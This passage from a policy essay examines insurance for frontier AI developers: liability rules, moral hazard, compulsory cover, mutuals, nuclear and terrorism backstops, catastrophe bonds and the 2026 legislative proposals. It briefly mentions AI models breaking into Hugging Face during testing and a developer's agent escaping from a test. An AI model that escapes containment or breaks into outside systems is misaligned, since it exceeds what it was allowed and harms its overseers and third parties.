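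Trout's historical example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed over those years, so we cannot credit insurers with the whole decline.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for it overlooks its effect on insurance, and that the gain in safety may not justify the extra cost of cover. Strict liability also cannot help a victim who does not know AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The victim and the insurer may see only an ordinary cyberattack.

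Disclosure laws also narrow the gap, by making incidents harder to hide. Trout says that breach notification laws led cyber insurers and their customers to put more effort into reducing harm. He and his critics largely agree on disclosure, and both support California's SB 53. Schwarcz and Wolff go further, arguing that only rules imposed in advance, such as mandatory audits and tests, are likely to change developers' safeguards significantly.

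### Users, attackers and governments

Insurance can also make a model's users less careful. A hospital with generous cover for AI errors may be less willing to pay a radiologist to check each scan, unless its insurer requires the check. Less careful use may raise the developer's expected liability even though the model has not changed.

Insurance can also affect people who mean to cause harm. A kidnapper who knows that a victim has ransom insurance may expect a larger payment. Trout finds some anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance reduced kidnapping, but also that insurers have worked hard to limit the problem where such insurance is legal. He attributes part of their success to the small number of insurers offering it, which makes it easier for them to agree on how to handle demands. The $5 million ransom policy on the Polar carried this risk, and so does ransomware cover.

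A government that attacks ships to close a strait does not profit from the insurance payout, so war cover probably does less to encourage attacks. The shipowner has little power over the attacker but can change the route, wait or refuse to sail, and a higher premium mainly affects that choice. In the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, no deductible or discount could have reduced the number of missiles fired. An underwriter could therefore charge similar ships the same rate without much weakening their owners' efforts to avoid losses.

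A flat rate would do more damage in AI insurance. Attackers may try to misuse a model, but the developer decides how the model responds, who can use it and how closely to monitor its users. A careful developer and a careless one would pay the same premium, even though they could present very different risks.

Governments can create moral hazard without selling insurance. If the developer in the example expected the state to pay everything above $1 billion, the measure would save it only $20 million a year, as if it had $1 billion in assets. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster or to let an essential industry collapse. He compares the problem to that of the banks that were too big to fail in 2008. A developer whose models run in banks and hospitals may have more reason to expect a rescue than one that mainly offers a chatbot.

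### Studies of insurance and accidents

The clearest evidence that monitoring can make people take more care comes from car insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American insurer that offered drivers a chance at a discount if they let it track their driving. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and that those who did then became 30% safer. The programme was voluntary, so drivers forced to accept monitoring might respond differently.

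Trout also cites research on leaks from underground fuel tanks. In one study, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) used 14 years of records from individual sites. Some tank owners relied on a state fund that did not charge more for risky tanks, while others bought private insurance that did. Closing a state fund and moving owners to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. Private insurers could also check features that affect the risk, such as a tank's age, so the move was close to replacing a flat premium with a verified discount.

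Judson Boomhower (2019) studied judgment-proof companies in the Texas oil and gas industry, where a rule required producers to arrange financial cover for environmental costs they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect, small producers' environmental performance improved and they produced less, so some of the benefit came from reduced production as well as safer operation.

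Other studies found little benefit or even harm. Trout cites two studies of Chinese pollution insurance. One found that insured companies took less care, and the other found at best a small improvement. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared American states as they adopted compulsory car insurance and found strong evidence that wider cover increased traffic deaths. Trout concludes that insurance is more likely to reduce large pollution accidents than small, frequent ones. This fits his theory, but only a few studies support it.

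Trout also credits insurers with part of the improvement at American nuclear plants, where critical safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten. A strict federal regulator oversaw the plants throughout, and no comparable group of plants went uninsured, so the insurers' share of the improvement is unknown.

Very unlikely disasters may differ from car crashes and tank leaks. In an experiment that Trout cites, moral hazard was weaker when a loss was very improbable, perhaps because people ignore such risks whether or not they are insured. If developers behave the same way, insuring them against a catastrophe would make them only slightly less careful, and a yearly premium might at least make them notice the risk.

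## Compulsory cover, industry mutuals and government backstops

The largest developers can operate without outside cover, so insurers could hold back a release only if the law required those developers to have it. Texas similarly required its small oil producers to arrange financial cover, and their environmental record improved afterwards. A law meant to control frontier releases would have to do more than make developers buy a policy, and its effect would depend heavily on who sold the cover.

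### What the law would have to add

Weil and Arnold (2025) commented in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably will not work without liability. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If an AI accident did $10 billion of damage but the law made the developer pay for only $100 million of it, the insurer would base its price on the $100 million and have little reason to worry about the rest.

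In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability, which American law already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* describes a different American tradition, in which the country adopted federal standards for several foundational technologies, including railroads, and removed or severely limited providers' liability for other people's misuse of their products. Many providers remained liable for their own misconduct. If Congress treated AI the same way, a compulsory policy might pay when a developer's agent escaped from a test, but not when a criminal used the model to attack a hospital.

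The duty to insure would also have to apply to each model. Trout's proposals apply it to the developer, which could buy a year's policy and release several models before the insurer could change the terms. A law could forbid a developer to deploy a model until an insurer had named that model in the policy, much as each large tanker needs its own certificate. The law would have to say whether deployment includes use by the developer's own staff, since OpenAI was only testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. Some authority would have to check the certificates and be able to stop a model that lacked one.

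### A $100 million mandate and a $2 billion mandate

Trout compares two versions of compulsory cover, and prefers the narrower one.

| Design choice | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic harms |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
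| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic failures of AI agents |
| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including captives | Financially strong insurers, but no pure captives |

Trout expects several specialists in unusual risks to compete for the business under the broad mandate. They would raise prices to allow for uncertainty, but also have reason to lower them to win customers and collect claims data. Most would set a rough price and correct it as claims came in. If the law accepted financially weak insurers, some might charge far too little. Other insurers would probably exclude AI from their ordinary policies faster and sell AI cover as an extra, so businesses would at least know what they were covered for.

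The largest developers would meet this mandate with captives, without changing what they do. Some might not need a captive. OpenAI's reported $300 million policy is three times the required limit, although its exclusions are unknown. The cost would matter more to small companies. At the usual price of technology errors and omissions cover, a $100 million policy would cost $300,000 to $3 million a year.

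Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if they could. If the law forbade this, they would give catastrophes some attention, but not much for a $100 million policy that also covered many smaller harms. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group, and at worst give the job to someone already busy.

The narrow mandate would require $2 billion of cover, which a developer of Anthropic's size could easily afford but would struggle to find. Trout expects supply to fail much above $500 million, and a developer with only that much cover could not lawfully operate. If insurers did offer $2 billion at the 6% to 10% of the limit that he expects for smaller policies, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic took in that much in about two days in the first half of 2026.

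Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory", so he would pair the mandate with help for developers that form a mutual, and a threat to force insurers to provide the cover if they don't.

### A mutual of developers or a forced pool of insurers

Suppose five developers each pay $400 million into a mutual, giving it enough to pay one full $2 billion claim. If one developer causes a catastrophe, it loses its own $400 million and the other four lose $1.6 billion between them, so they would have good reason to inspect its safeguards beforehand. But the claim would also empty the fund, and unless the mutual had reinsurance, none of the five could lawfully operate until they had refilled it.

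*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. Dattani co-founded AIUC, where Trout works. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done in their industry. This would bring in expertise that insurers lack.

If an industry mutual refused to cover a new model, the decision would come from the applicant's competitors, who own the insurer. They might refuse because the model was dangerous or because it was better than theirs, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. They might also be too lenient, since each would need the others' approval later. A developer they turned away could bring an antitrust suit, and the insurance exemption from antitrust law does not protect boycotts. Letting independent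 staff decide would reduce these problems, but the members would still own the insurer.

Trout's precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear operators. It mainly covers damage to its members' plants and the cost of outages, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. The mutual shows that companies in a dangerous industry can insure each other. However, many of its members sold electricity in different regions, so they competed less with one another than AI developers do.

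The alternative is a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers share a risk that the ordinary market will not cover. Insurance regulators approve such associations to make cover available, so the law might well require this one to sell to every developer. It could not then stop a release by refusing cover, but it could charge more for a model without adequate safeguards or make those safeguards a condition of cover. Trout expects an association to charge substantially more than a mutual and invest less in preventing accidents. Developers might form the mutual to avoid this.

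### How American nuclear insurance works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for combining private and shared cover. Private insurers would then provide only $60 million for a reactor accident, so the government promised up to $500 million more. Contributions from reactor operators later replaced most of the government's cover.

Today each large nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs more, every operator pays an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $166 million per reactor including a surcharge. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors taking part, the two layers provide roughly $16.3 billion.

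For a $4 billion accident, the site's insurer would pay $500 million. The operators would share the other $3.5 billion, or about $37 million for each of 95 reactors. The operator responsible would pay the same share per reactor as everyone else.

The law caps liability at the total of the two layers. Above that, the operator owes nothing and Congress must consider how else to compensate the victims. For commercial reactors, the law no longer guarantees a particular sum from the federal government, so CSIS overstates the government's role when it describes it as backing both layers. The shared layer has never had to pay. Even the Three Mile Island accident cost the liability insurers only about $71 million.

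A shared layer would be much harder to build for frontier AI because so few companies develop it. Five companies sharing the same $3.5 billion would owe $700 million each. A $20 billion layer would require up to $4 billion from each, which Anthropic could pay but a start-up probably could not. One attack method might also work against several developers' models, so the companies meant to pay for each other's accidents could all have accidents at the same time.

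The liability cap would also be harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power, because engineers can model how far radiation might spread from a reactor at a fixed site, and nobody has a comparable estimate for a model with millions of users. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, because developers and insurers probably would not take much more care beyond a certain level of damage. But if the cap proved too low, the public would bear the losses above it.

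Nuclear insurers have also never been the only check on unsafe reactors, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant and proof of cover is one condition of the licence. When private insurance fell short, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to help the industry grow. So in the closest precedent for compulsory AI cover, the government kept insurers' reluctance from holding the industry back.

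### Terrorism cover in the United States and Britain

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer this cover to business customers, who can turn it down. The government pays part of the losses if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack and total insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme.

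An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million of losses would thus pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. According to CSIS, AIUC warned in a July study that the scheme works in practice as a subsidy, and cited evidence that it has created moral hazard.

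The Treasury has never certified an attack as an act of terrorism, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The trigger for an AI scheme would be harder to define, because it might depend on whether a model caused a loss or merely helped someone cause it. CSIS wants the law to specify the type of model failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides. Otherwise, it warns, litigation over the trigger could take up the scheme's first decade.

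The British government charges for its backstop to terrorism insurance. Insurers created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London had driven commercial reinsurers out of the market. They pay premiums to Pool Re, which has built up a fund for claims and pays the Treasury to guarantee any claims the fund can't cover. An equivalent for AI could collect money before the first disaster, but charging every developer the same premium would not reward safety.

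Both terrorism schemes keep offices and shops insurable against attacks that their owners can do little to prevent. Neither was meant to control which buildings open. A developer has far more control over its model than these owners have over attacks, so the same kind of support would do more to weaken its incentive to take care.

### Catastrophe bonds and a staged backstop

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly return called a coupon. The coupon would be tied to a safety index, so developers with weak practices would pay more.

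The article assumes an expected loss of 2% of the invested money each year. Investors would want that 2% plus four to six times that amount for the uncertainty, for a total coupon of 10% to 14%. If each of five developers paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds a licence condition. Even that would fall short of the $10 billion needed to meet Trout's mandate of $2 billion for each of five developers.

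The bond's trigger could be a court's award of damages, which would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release money faster but might not match the harm. One compromise is to set the money aside when the event occurs and pay it out after a court confirms liability. The trigger could also be total AI losses across the industry, but then a developer's bond might pay out because of a rival's accident.

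AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest a greater danger than developers or regulators had assumed. That is possible, but investors might also refuse because the trigger was untested, or because the bond could lose its value just as AI shares crashed. A regulator that treated a failed sale as proof of danger could therefore block a safe model.

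CSIS prefers a layered government scheme. AIUC's study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (the title given in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*), suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Under CSIS's scheme, federal money would cover losses beyond both, so that insurers and developers would lose their own money first. CSIS would also wait until an incident database and a national map of AI exclusions had shown which losses were truly uninsurable.

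CSIS says that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. But expecting a rescue could still make developers less careful, even if no catastrophe occurred for decades. That risk is also a good reason for Congress to wait for data, although near misses may be the only data on catastrophes it ever gets.

### Licensed verifiers as an alternative

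The main alternative to compulsory insurance is a system of licensed verifiers. LawAI objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. CSIS argues that a public licence and bans on verifiers holding shares in their customers would limit this conflict of interest, and that an insurer could use a verifier's findings and still have its own money at risk. Fathom, which developed the verifier model, paid for CSIS's research.

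Verifiers could help insurers or compete with them, depending on what developers gain by passing verification. In Connecticut's pilot, which begins in July 2027, certification will count as evidence in court. Ohio's House Bill 628 would go further and have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked for. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hid a serious risk discovered later. If the verifier simply missed a dangerous flaw, the victim would probably lose. The developer's insurer would then have less to pay and less reason to look for such flaws itself.

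Verification can avoid this effect if it brings no protection from lawsuits. In the Washington Examiner, Fathom supports making verification mandatory for the most powerful models, with the government setting the acceptable level of risk. The verifier would then judge whether a model met a public standard, whereas an insurer asks whether covering it would be profitable.

### The bills of 2026 and the developers' positions

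Congress has spent more time on verifiers and government blocking powers than on insurance. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. According to CSIS, the draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and be checked again every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a single fine of that size would not by itself have made it worthwhile to delay deployment.

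*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The Trump administration also turned to legal liability to enforce AI safety, which would lead to disputes over who pays, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. These proposals could give insurers more liability to cover, but none appears to require developers to buy insurance.

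Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

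Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft preserved state common law on liability and its threshold did not absolve companies of liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that the government should be able to stop a model before arguing about it in court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

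Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for AI legislation on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they include risk assessments, mandatory testing, access for outside evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The government could block a model's release, internal training or internal use if it presented an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton does not list compulsory insurance among the measures. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI took part in AIUC's study, but that does not commit either company to its layered scheme.

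Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### If nobody sells the cover, or the state sells it to everyone

If Congress adopted the $2 billion mandate and no insurer offered the cover, every frontier developer would have to stop, however careful it was. Insurers would not have distinguished careful developers from careless ones, and the mandate would amount to a ban on frontier AI, which Congress could have passed openly.

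Suppose the government sells developers $2 billion of cover for $30 million a year. A careful developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss has an expected loss of $20 million a year, while a careless one with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $100 million. Both would get an insurance certificate at the same price, so the insurance requirement would not keep either from deploying, and the careless developer would receive an implicit subsidy of $70 million a year.

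To hold back only the dangerous releases, an insurer must be willing to cover some models, free to refuse others, and able to tell which are dangerous.

| Seller of the compulsory cover | Likely effect on releases |
|---|---|
| Ordinary insurers | Almost everyone stops, because a $2 billion limit is out of reach |
| Mutual of developers | Rivals decide which models may go ahead |
| Association that must sell to everyone | Price and safety conditions may cause delays, but refusal cannot |
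| Investors in catastrophe bonds | A developer stops if its bond does not sell |
| Government at one low price | Everyone who can pay goes ahead |
| Government with prices and conditions based on risk | Officials decide, much as in licensing |

A legislature could avoid an immediate ban by first requiring only as much cover as insurers would sell, perhaps $300 million, and raising the requirement as a mutual built up capital. The early policies would put little private money at risk compared with the losses from a catastrophe, but inspectors would gain experience, and insurers could refuse the worst applicants while still covering others.

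Trout (2024) earlier proposed that the government insure developers and charge them compulsory premiums based on risk. This would avoid subsidizing careless developers, and the government would not need a private insurer to pass on the incentive. Officials would still have to estimate a risk that insurers cannot price. Trout suggests prediction markets might help, though they would need considerable work first. He also accepts that the financial argument fails for existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

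Political pressure would tend to push down the price the state charges for cover. Japan's parliament passed its tanker guarantee before the European insurance ban took effect, and the US government offered shipowners reinsurance within a week of the start of the war with Iran. Congress also created backstops for nuclear power and terrorism risks when private cover fell short. In each case, the government wanted the insured activity to continue. A government that wants its AI developers to stay ahead of China's would probably also step in if they couldn't get private cover.

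### Who should hold the veto

Insurers would be poor judges of whether the public should accept a new model. CSIS notes that they are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, but generally do not tell them which risks to cover. If a model could speed up medical research, its insurer would receive the premium but little of the benefit, so the insurer might refuse to cover a model that most people would want.

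An insurer could also approve a model that most people would reject, because its loss stops at the policy limit and it can ignore harm that no victim could sue over. Trout points out that liability law works poorly for harm that is spread thinly across many people or has no clear cause.

Insurers that sell compulsory cover might lobby to reduce the liability it covers. Trout doubts they would succeed, because victims' lawyers lobby too and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. He is more concerned that private regulation could keep governments from developing their own expertise, but he argues that private and government regulation can support each other, as they did with airbags.

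The main argument for leaving the decision to insurers is that legislation is slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. CSIS points to American cybersecurity, where Congress debated for decades and passed laws that covered only particular sectors. In Europe, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and formally withdrew it in 2025.

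This argument supports insurers that act on their own, but it does not favour compulsory insurance over public licensing, because both need a law. Once Congress has passed a law, an agency can decide individual cases much faster than Congress could. Mowshowitz writes that the government restricted Fable 5 in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. That is a reason to define the power to impose such restrictions, and its limits, in advance.

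A law could also treat an insurer's refusal as a warning rather than a final decision. If no insurer would cover a model, an agency might have 30 days to test it and either block the release or sell the developer state cover at a price based on the results. The developer could appeal to a court. Insurers would still decide whether to risk their own money, while publicly accountable officials would decide whether the model could be released. Those officials would still face pressure to approve it, and would have to decide under their own names.
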